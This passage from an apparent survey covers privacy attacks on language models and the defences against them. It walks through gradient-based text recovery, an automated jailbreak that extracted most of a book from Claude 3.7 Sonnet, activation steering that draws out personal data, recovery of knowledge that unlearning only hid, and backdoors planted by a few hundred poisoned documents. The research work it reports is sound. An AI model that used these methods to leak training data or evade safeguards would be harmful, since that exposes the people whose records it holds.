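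*LoRIF* (2026) describes one such scheme. It shrinks each layer's gradient by multiplying it on both sides by random matrices:

$$\tilde{G} = P_{\mathrm{in}}^{\top}\,\big(X^{\top}\,\delta Y\big)\,P_{\mathrm{out}}$$

DAGER exploits the product in brackets, where $\delta Y$ stands for the error signals. *LoRIF* then approximates the result, a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix, with $c$ pairs of vectors, which take $c(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers to store instead of $d_1 d_2$. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 64 and $c$ is 1, a layer needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096, and attribution still works reasonably well.

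The random matrices alone probably wouldn't protect a short text. Each column of $\tilde{G}$ is still a weighted sum of token embeddings, now shrunk by $P_{\mathrm{in}}$. The tool has to keep $P_{\mathrm{in}}$ to shrink every new query the same way. An attacker who obtains $P_{\mathrm{in}}$ and the gradients could shrink the whole vocabulary and run DAGER's check in the smaller space, as long as the text has fewer tokens than both $d_1$ and $d_2$. The LoRA experiments support this reasoning, because DAGER recovered most of the text from LoRA gradients, which are also full gradients multiplied by a thin matrix on one side.

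The second step of compression should protect more. With $c = 1$, each layer keeps a single blend of the text's embeddings, so DAGER has no slice to test. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) gives a lower limit of $B(d+1)$ numbers for identifying $B$ records that each have $d$ continuous features and a label, or 3,073 numbers for one colour thumbnail. Text can be identified from fewer numbers because each token comes from a fixed list.

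An attacker could also guess whole texts, compress their gradients and compare the results with the stored gradients, much as Li and Li do in their last step. Attribution tools are built to compare gradients, so the attacker may not need to modify one. Someone who already has a person's record could run a membership test by submitting the record and looking for a nearly exact match.

In some ways these stores are more exposed than the gradients in federated learning. Each record has its own gradient, so the attacker faces a batch of one, the easiest case in every experiment above. The store may also list each record's source. *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients during training and labels each with its source file, so that a company can answer audit questions under the EU's AI Act. However, the weights change throughout training, so an attacker with only the finished model would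 compute slightly different gradients from the stored ones, and the mismatch would act as noise that hinders the attack.

A stored gradient can be personal data even if nobody can read it directly. If a patient asks a hospital to delete a letter, the hospital should also delete the gradient computed from it.

Experiments could test how much compression is enough. Researchers could compress the gradients of made-up medical letters at several values of $c$, then give an attacker the stored numbers, the random matrices and the finished weights. At each setting, they would count the names and diagnoses recovered and measure how well attribution still works. They would also run the same attack with the finished weights alone to see how much the stored numbers help the attacker.

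## Extracting memorized text with and without access to internals

Even after a developer deletes stored gradients, the finished model may still repeat passages of its training data word for word, which researchers call *verbatim memorization*. Many attacks that exploit it use only prompts, so access to the activations helps an attacker only if it extracts more text than good prompts do.

### How likely a model is to repeat a passage

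A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The same prompt may therefore produce training text on one attempt and something else on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, treat memorization as a matter of probability for this reason. They split a training passage $z$ into a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, and calculate

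$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} P(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

This is the chance that the model, prompted with the prefix, writes exactly the suffix.

Suppose a letter in the training data contains "Please return the form to Amara Lindqvist", and the name takes up four tokens. A model that has memorized the letter might give those tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Their product is 0.34, so the model would produce the name in about one attempt in three. A model that never trained on the letter might give them 0.05, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.02, and would produce the name about once in ten billion attempts.

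Cooper and colleagues use suffixes of 50 tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole suffix is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. They count a passage as memorized if the suffix's probability, $p_z$, is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. To check this threshold, they ran the test on books published after Meta had finished training its open model Llama 3.1. In one of these books, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed, and no other passage had a probability as high as $10^{-15}$.

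A researcher can measure $p_z$ without generating any text, by running the passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each correct token. A developer who has the training data and the model can therefore check every passage for exposure. An attacker who doesn't have the data has to prompt the model and search its output.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text by sampling large numbers of outputs from a language model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to print training text.

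Studies of memorization often report an average rate over random passages, which is low for most models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But Cooper and colleagues found that the rate varied enormously between books. The table gives the share of each book's text that the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens.

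| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All three models had been trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given only the first few words of the first chapter.

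Commercial services add safeguards against extraction and give users less control over how the model generates text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They supplied a book's opening words, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter* nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first but produced 95.8% of the book after an automated jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts to jailbreak and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book.

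These were the most successful runs, but most experiments on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models are more than a year old. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 reflects its safeguards as much as its memory, since a refusal doesn't show what the weights contain. Only someone with access to the output probabilities could separate the two.

Extracting famous books from a model is a poor guide to extracting personal records, because the books are quoted and copied all over the internet, while a patient's letter may occur once in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on a small private collection is a closer comparison, and researchers have tested whether access to internals helps in that setting.

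### What steering adds to prompting

Adding a direction to a model's activations can push it towards the subject of its fine-tuning data. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions that push a model towards personally identifiable information (PII) of any kind. The attacker has the model's weights but none of its training data. The attacker first has the model generate a large amount of text and marks every email address, phone number or name in it. The attacker then uses gradients to find a direction that makes the marked tokens more likely, and adds that direction to the activations while the model generates new text.

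The researchers fine-tuned three open models on two collections of real emails, one from the energy company Enron and one from members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). They ran existing prompt attacks with and without steering and counted the distinct personal details that matched the training data. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, using prompts from an earlier attack that were optimised to draw out personal details.

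| Details | Enron, prompts only | Enron, with steering | W3C, prompts only | W3C, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 11,140 | 12,186 | 3,840 | 273 |
| Phone numbers | 4,078 | 4,766 | 901 | 981 |
| Names | 38,411 | 51,810 | 8,071 | 7,419 |

Steering produced 13,399 more Enron names, a rise of about a third, but with it the attack recovered almost no W3C email addresses. Across all three models, steering helped in 12 of 18 cases with the optimised prompts, and in 15 of 18 with a simpler attack that starts from no text. An attacker can run the attack with and without steering and keep both sets of results, so the failures waste only computing time.

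This is nearly the subtraction that defines marginal leakage, since both attackers used the same prompts and had the same number of texts scored. But the steered attacker had the advantage of generating 400,000 texts, 200,000 to find the direction and 200,000 for the attack, while the attacker with only prompts generated 200,000 in total. With another 200,000, the attacker with only prompts would surely have found some more details.

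Many of the gains from steering are also too small to mean much. Marchyok and colleagues tested two prompt attacks that they describe as functionally similar. On GPT-Neo, the smallest model, one found 15,723 Enron names and the other found 21,651. Steering raised the second figure to 21,767. Since the two attacks differed by nearly 6,000 names, a gain of 116 could easily be due to chance or a minor detail of the setup. The results for the larger models on the Enron emails are harder to dismiss.

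The direction apparently does not encode the records themselves. In a test on email addresses, the researchers varied how many of the marked addresses were real ones from the training data, and the attack did best when only a quarter were. If the direction pointed at memorized records, one would expect the attack to do better with more real addresses.

More likely, it makes the model write an address or a name at that point, and the model then fills in the details as it normally would, sometimes from memory and sometimes by invention. The counts include only details that match the training data, so they don't measure how many the model invented. An attacker without the training data would need something like a membership test to tell the memorized details from the invented ones.

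When a question has few possible answers, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model memorized anything, because the model may have guessed. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) describes a test in which researchers ask models about the sexual orientation of public figures, first with ordinary prompts and then with activation steering. A model steered into answering will sometimes be right by chance, and a wrong answer could still do harm if someone believed it.

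An attacker with brief access to the weights could also build the direction into the model permanently, so that later users get more personal details with ordinary prompt attacks. In tests on GPT-Neo, this increased the number of details extracted in 7 of 12 cases, by up to 199.

### Suppressing features tied to personal data

The direction that draws out personal details can also be used to suppress them. When Marchyok and colleagues subtracted it from GPT-Neo's activations, leakage fell in every case they tested. With the simpler attack, the number of names found in the W3C emails fell from 4,017 to 3,090. With the optimised prompts on the Enron data, subtraction removed nearly all the leakage, but the model's text also deteriorated.

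Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, aim to intervene more precisely by acting on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first train a simple classifier on each layer of the model to tell text with email addresses from text without, and choose the layer where it works best. They then train a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer. Finally, they run 1,538 Enron emails through the model, note which features are most active on the addresses, and set those features to zero whenever the model generates text. A variant leaves the features on but shifts them away from the pattern typical of email addresses.

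To measure leakage, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the Enron emails and prompted it for the addresses of 3,300 people, with four prompts per person. Without a defence, 5.15% of the prompts produced the right address. The table compares changes to the autoencoder's features with the same changes to the model's neurons, which are the individual numbers in its activations. Usefulness is the average accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions.

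| Defence | Leakage, features | Usefulness, features | Leakage, neurons | Usefulness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 set to zero | 0.03% | 58.3% | 2.83% | 58.1% |
| 2,000 set to zero | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Strong shift of selected ones | 0.0% | 58.2% | 0.03% | 58.1% |

Setting features to zero clearly works better than setting neurons to zero. With the shift, features and neurons work almost equally well, so a developer might get most of the benefit without training an autoencoder. Finding the features takes little data. With 1% of the example emails, setting features to zero still reduced leakage to 0.05%.

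The quiz questions probably miss the defence's main drawback. A model that has lost the features for email addresses may be unable to write any address, including a hospital's public contact address, and questions about physics wouldn't reveal that. The four prompts are also fixed, and Frikha and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence, who could try to get an address in pieces or in another format.

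A bigger limitation is that the defence does not change the weights. It protects a model that a company runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Removing the information from the weights would avoid this problem.

### Unlearning that hides what it should delete

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. It appeals to developers because the reliable alternative, retraining without the data, is very expensive for a large model. Developers usually judge the result by asking the model questions, and several studies have used the model's internals to check whether the knowledge is really gone.

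Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The usual test is a multiple-choice quiz where the model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The main figures here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng.

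That result requires only output probabilities, but examining the neurons helped to explain it. In some models, including those that looked most successful on the standard quiz, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts later computation. In others, the answer seems to form partway through the layers and is then suppressed just before the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

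Earlier work had reached similar conclusions using other methods. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2025) identified the directions in the weights of two open models that hold particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these directions and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Deleting the directions removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks that try to recover it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how unlearning can create new neurons that suppress an answer while the neurons holding the knowledge stay intact. Later training can disrupt the suppressing neurons, and the answer returns.

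*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* turns this kind of inspection into a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge erased). It uses a model trained on all the data, a second model trained without the data to be forgotten, and the unlearned model. The researchers first copy hidden states from the second model into the first to find the layers that encode the knowledge. Then they copy the unlearned model's states into the first model and measure how much of the knowledge survives. Comparison with a model trained without the data is a demanding standard, but for a large model, training that second model takes as much compute as the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

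### Who can bring the knowledge back

Inspecting a model's internals can expose a failed deletion that questioning the model would miss. It could also show an attacker where the hidden knowledge is and what blocks it. The experiments by Shone and Dunlap offer an attacker little direct help, because returning neurons to their earlier state requires the original model, and anyone who has that can question it directly. But someone who has only the unlearned model might be able to use the findings about how the blocking works.

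Someone with a model's weights already has other options. According to Ifeng's report, Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the deleted facts also restored others that couldn't be inferred from them. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Access to the weights may not even be necessary. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Microsoft Research describes a controlled study in which changed questions and strategic prompts revealed information that had seemed forgotten in standard tests. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 84.3%.

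Some recovery figures are probably too high. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems raised scores on a hazardous-knowledge quiz for five of six unlearning methods. When the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% seemed genuine. The rest contradicted themselves or were close to gibberish.

Deleting a fact precisely is difficult partly because a model spreads each fact over many neurons and uses the same neurons for unrelated facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found one neuron that helps produce the word "John" both in the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and as the author of the fourth Gospel. Ifeng reports that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons.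 When they disrupted the neurons that help recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges. Similarly, a model made to forget a patient's diagnosis might give a plausible but wrong one.

None of this measures how well unlearning removes personal records. The November study tested hazardous knowledge. Facts about cybersecurity probably appear in many training documents, while a patient's letter may appear in only one. A record that appears only once might be easier to delete. It would also be harder to recover, because ranking the right answer first among four takes only two bits of information, while writing out a ten-digit phone number takes about 33. But a partly hidden record could still reveal a fact with few possible values, such as whether a test came back positive. A hospital that has to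 remove a letter from a small fine-tuned model can avoid this uncertainty by fine-tuning the original public model again without the letter.

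## Differential privacy and what it costs interpretability

*Differential privacy* (DP) limits a record's effect on a model during training, whereas unlearning tries to remove that effect afterward. DP's proof covers attackers who have the weights, as well as attacks not yet invented. But a private model is less capable, and some researchers argue that it is also harder to explain and audit.

### The limit on any one record

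Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many different models. DP requires that adding or removing one record barely changes how likely each result is. Let $F$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, give the standard definition. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

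$$\Pr[F(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ (delta) allows for a small chance that the protection fails, and developers set it close to zero.

This directly limits membership inference. Let $S$ contain every model that would lead an attacker to flag a certain person's record as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR). If $\delta$ is negligible,

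$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

The definition also applies to the models that would lead the attacker not to flag the record, which gives a second limit, $\mathrm{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \mathrm{FPR})$. The lower of the two limits applies. The table gives this limit for an attacker who may wrongly flag 1% of non-members, along with the best possible accuracy when half the candidates are members.

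| Epsilon | Most members an attack can identify | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Random guessing would identify 1% of members. A budget of 8 therefore gives almost no protection in the worst case, where the attacker knows every training record except one, as in the attack by Balle and colleagues. Few real attackers know that much. Manna and Sett cite Lowy and colleagues, who found that budgets of 7 or more can still defend adequately against existing attacks. A new attack could change that finding, but the limits in the table hold for any attack.

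DP still lets a model learn about people in general. If thousands of records show that a drug causes dizziness, a model trained on them reveals something about everyone who takes the drug. This isn't a leak under DP's definition, because the model would have learned the same thing without any one patient's record.

### Clipped gradients and added noise

Most developers who train with DP use *DP-SGD*, a modified form of ordinary gradient descent. Each record enters each batch at random, with a small fixed probability, so an attacker can't know which steps used it. The procedure then computes a separate gradient for each record and *clips* it, which means shrinking it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer:

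$$\tilde{g}_r = \nabla L(r, W_t) \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\nabla L(r, W_t)\|}\right)$$

For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping with $C = 1$ scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping matters most for unusual records, which would otherwise have the largest effect on the weights.

Next, the procedure adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{r \in B} \tilde{g}_r + \sigma C z\right)$$

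Here $b$ is the expected number of records in the batch $B$, $z$ is a list of random Gaussian numbers, one for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Every step uses a little of the privacy budget. An accounting program adds up the total, and the developer chooses $\sigma$ so that the whole training run stays within the budget.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on batch size, so the noise is smaller relative to the training signal in a larger batch. Training a useful model privately therefore requires huge batches, which take a lot of computation to process.

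### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest trained with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier model, Gemma 2, in batches of about 518,000 sequences.

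With the published settings, the noise added in one step is about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient any one sequence can contribute. But half a million gradients that point in roughly the same direction can add up to a vector much longer than the noise, so the model still learns what they have in common.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person or document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence.

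The guarantee weakens for groups of sequences. If $k$ sequences change together, the definition applies $k$ times and the budget becomes $k\varepsilon$. For VaultGemma, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate could identify at most 7.4% of single sequences, 54.6% of pairs and 99.8% of groups of three. A patient who appears in three sequences therefore has almost no guarantee, though the model may still have learned nothing about that patient.

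In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) gives the example of a social security number that appears in several languages. An attacker might still extract the number, but could not tell which language it leaked from.

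Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no matches, even when allowing small differences, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. The guarantee allows for memorization of repeated text, so this result doesn't contradict it. VaultGemma's training data isn't public, so the researchers could not count how often each passage occurs in it, and five is probably an underestimate for many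 passages.

Training VaultGemma with differential privacy made it much less capable. The table compares its scores with those of a non-private model of the same size and those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
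| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%. Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data but is twice the size, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of the articles existed.

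They found a similar drawback when fine-tuning an older model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI. The score rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but fell to 31.6% with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8. The private model had apparently learned the style of the articles but few of the facts. This complicates auditing such a model for leaks, because a name or date in its output is more likely to be invented.

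No newer or larger language model trained from scratch with DP appears to have come out since VaultGemma. Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of DP at production scale in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has also used the library to fine-tune models with several billion parameters. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private training from scratch, but it protects only the fine-tuning records. Anything the model memorized earlier remains in it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

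### Analysis that costs no extra privacy

Under the *post-processing* rule, analyzing a differentially private model can't make it less private, as long as the analysis doesn't use the training records. Suppose an auditor runs such an analysis $f$ on the weights. For any set of possible findings, $f$ gives a finding in that set exactly when the model belongs to a corresponding set of models. The definition of DP applies to every set of models, so the findings satisfy the same guarantee as the weights, with the same epsilon and delta.

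The rule covers most of the tools and attacks in earlier sections. The limits on membership inference still hold if an attacker searches the weights for training images, computes a Hessian or has a verbalizer describe the activations. Access to the weights may still help an attacker within those limits. If a black-box attack identifies 2% of members and the guarantee allows 7.4%, a white-box attack might identify more than 2%, but no more than 7.4%.

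The rule also lets auditors publish a list of a private model's features, or every description that a verbalizer gives of the model's activations on public text, without using any more of the privacy budget.

However, the rule doesn't cover a tool that uses the raw training records itself, such as a sparse autoencoder trained on them, a feature display that shows real passages from them, or an attribution tool that stores their gradients. It also doesn't cover the generative model used for recourse in the credit experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

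In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues trained a classifier of brain recordings with DP-SGD, but used the raw training data to build the tool that generates counterfactual explanations. With an epsilon of 3, access to the counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack from 27% to 79%. They conclude that explanations can substantially undermine the privacy gains of DP.

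The explanation tool was outside the guarantee from the start, so the result isn't evidence against the post-processing rule. It also doesn't clearly show that the tool leaked more than the guarantee allows, because an epsilon of 3 permits an attack accuracy of up to 95% when half the candidates are members. The starting figure of 27% is below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced set of candidates, so the test set was probably unbalanced. Repeating the experiment with a tool built on public data would help show how much of the leak came from the tool.

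Query records are the other exception, since DP-SGD protects only training records. SIPIT, a method for recovering prompts from hidden states, works just as well on text the model never trained on, so VaultGemma's hidden states should reveal a user's prompt about as readily as any other model's. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a service could protect queries by adding DP noise to the explanations. But then a person who asked twice about the same decision would get two different explanations and would have little reason to trust either.

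### Explanations of private models

DP also affects the quality of explanations, though researchers disagree about how much. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues in which DP-SGD severely damaged explanations across many types of model and data. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports harm to explanations of decision trees, which are among the easiest models to interpret. Rust and Søgaard cite a 2021 study by Naidu and colleagues as showing that DP is compatible with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the important parts of an image, but *Explanations Leak* cites the same study as showing significant visual degradation.

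Part of the disagreement is about what makes an explanation worse. Manna and Sett trained three types of network to detect pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with and without differential privacy, using privacy budgets from 0.4 to 10. Most of the private models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones. Manna and Sett then compared each private model's explanations with those of its ordinary counterpart, using X-rays for which both models had made the same diagnosis.

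The explanations hardly matched. For two of the five methods, they differed on more than 45% of pixels as to whether the pixel counted for or against the diagnosis, when chance would give about 50%. For the other three, the average correlation between the pixels' importance scores was never above 0.32, where 1 means the same ranking.

Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods don't work well with private models, but their test measures whether the explanations match those of the non-private model, not whether they are accurate. If DP-SGD leads a network to rely on different parts of an X-ray, a correct explanation should change too. Explanations may also differ between two non-private networks that start from different random weights, and comparing such networks would show how much of the mismatch is due to privacy. The result does show that an explanation of a hospital's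 private model can't be assumed to hold for the non-private version.

Differential privacy's effect on recourse depends on the method. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that counterfactuals for brain recordings needed changes of about the same size at every privacy budget, possibly because their tool drew on the same raw records each time. But the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% at an epsilon of 1. On a second dataset, which uses Wi-Fi signals to tell which building a person is in, it fell from 100% to 40%, so the model was usually wrong and an explanation of how to change its decisions would be of little use.

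Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Taming the Triangle*, describe another approach to recourse, in which people must make larger changes to get a different decision as privacy tightens. The noise makes the original model's decision boundary uncertain, so the advice has to include a safety margin. A loan applicant might then pay off more debt than necessary.

Explanations can also be made private. Patel and colleagues developed a method that adds noise while computing each explanation, which protects the data the explanation draws on. Every new explanation uses some of the privacy budget, so the method reuses earlier ones to save budget. According to Ferry and colleagues, explanation quality still fell as the privacy guarantee tightened. Ben Hmida and colleagues add that Patel's group also trained the model with DP-SGD, which made the model less useful.

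Some evidence suggests that differential privacy offers real protection. Allana and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found DP-SGD weakened membership attacks based on explanations, but only with settings strict enough to make the model noticeably worse. Cohen and Giryes found much the same with self-influence.

### Features inside private models

Most of these studies explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input. Auditors of language models are more interested in features inside the network, but no one appears to have published a study of sparse autoencoders, or any similar tool, on a language model trained with DP-SGD.

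The closest study, by Manna and Sett, compared the activations of private and ordinary image networks layer by layer. They were almost identical in the early layers and somewhat similar overall. Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2023), in *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, studied a language model, but they trained it on text whose words had been altered for privacy instead of using DP-SGD. Its internal representations changed substantially. They still captured properties of single words but captured relationships between longer stretches of text poorly. The altered text alone could have caused these changes, so the result is weak evidence about models like VaultGemma.

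VaultGemma's weights are public, so researchers could fill the gap. They would need to train a model of the same size on the same data without DP, since Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size. They could then train a sparse autoencoder on each model with the same public text, and compare how many features people can interpret and how well those features predict the model's behaviour. DP might remove features that respond to only a handful of documents and leave the common ones, but this is a guess.

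### What a private model hides from auditors

Some writers go further and argue that DP prevents certain kinds of audit altogether. The argument is strongest for training-data attribution, which traces an output back to particular records. Rust and Søgaard present a proof that a model becomes harder to explain through its single most influential record as privacy gets stronger. Let $p$ be the probability that training produces a model with a certain behaviour, and $p_1$ the same probability without that record. If $\delta$ is zero, the definition of DP implies

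$$p - p_1 \le (1 - e^{-\varepsilon})\,p$$

Removing the record can therefore lower the probability by at most about 10% of its value at an epsilon of 0.1, or 86% at an epsilon of 2.

Rust and Søgaard measure explainability by comparing the influence of the most influential record with that of the next. Differential privacy limits the influence of both records, so the ratio between them need not fall. In practice, an auditor is more likely to struggle because both effects are too small to measure.

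*Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) also treats private training as incompatible with attribution. But it notes that people can still explain the decisions of a model trained with federated learning through input features and circuits (the parts of the network that carry out a task). The same should hold for DP. An auditor looking for a hidden objective can study the model's behaviour without knowing which training record caused it.

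Harmful behaviour also tends to come from many records. In 2025, researchers found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour, in a language model. With 250 sequences and an epsilon of 2 for each, the group's budget is 500, which is too large to guarantee anything. The backdoor could therefore survive training with DP, and an auditor could still find it.

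VaultGemma's settings allow a rough estimate of whether it would survive. On average, each sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches, so 250 poisoned sequences would enter about 1,000 times in total. If they pushed the weights in the same direction by the maximum amount $C$ each time, their combined push would be about $1{,}000\,C$. The noise in that direction partly cancels out over the steps, leaving a standard deviation of $0.61 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \times C$, or about $190\,C$. The poisoned group's push would therefore be about five standard deviations of the noise, compared with only 0.02 for a single sequence.

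This is an optimistic estimate of how easily the group could be detected. It treats all the steps as equal in size and assumes that the documents all push the same way, which real documents would not do. If only a fifth of each push went in the shared direction, the signal would be about as large as the noise.

An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows that repeating a fact may not be enough for a model to learn it under DP. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places, some of which appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. Without DP, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With DP at an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them. The training set was apparently tiny, since the listed facts come to only 580 examples per pass, and the noise is much harder to overcome in small batches than in batches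 as large as VaultGemma's. Predicting whether a model trained with DP will learn from poisoned documents therefore requires knowing the batch size and the noise as well as the number of documents.

Differential privacy acts on the model itself, and a pattern that is missing from the weights can't affect the model's behaviour. If the noise keeps the model from learning a backdoor, an attacker can't trigger one, so the auditor who finds nothing hasn't missed a threat. For dangerous behaviour, this is a good reply to the claim that privacy stops auditors from seeing what they need to see.

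The reply doesn't help an auditor who is asking about the data. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer trained on one patient's letter without permission. A strong DP guarantee prevents anyone from answering that reliably from the weights, so the regulator would have to check the training data.

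## How auditors can limit the exposure of personal data

A regulator searching training data for one patient's letter may see many other patients' letters. Auditors looking for hidden objectives face a similar problem when their tools need activations from real conversations or gradients from real training records. How much personal data they see depends on the access the company grants them, and the risk also depends on what they are allowed to take away.

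### What embedded evaluators can see

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish.

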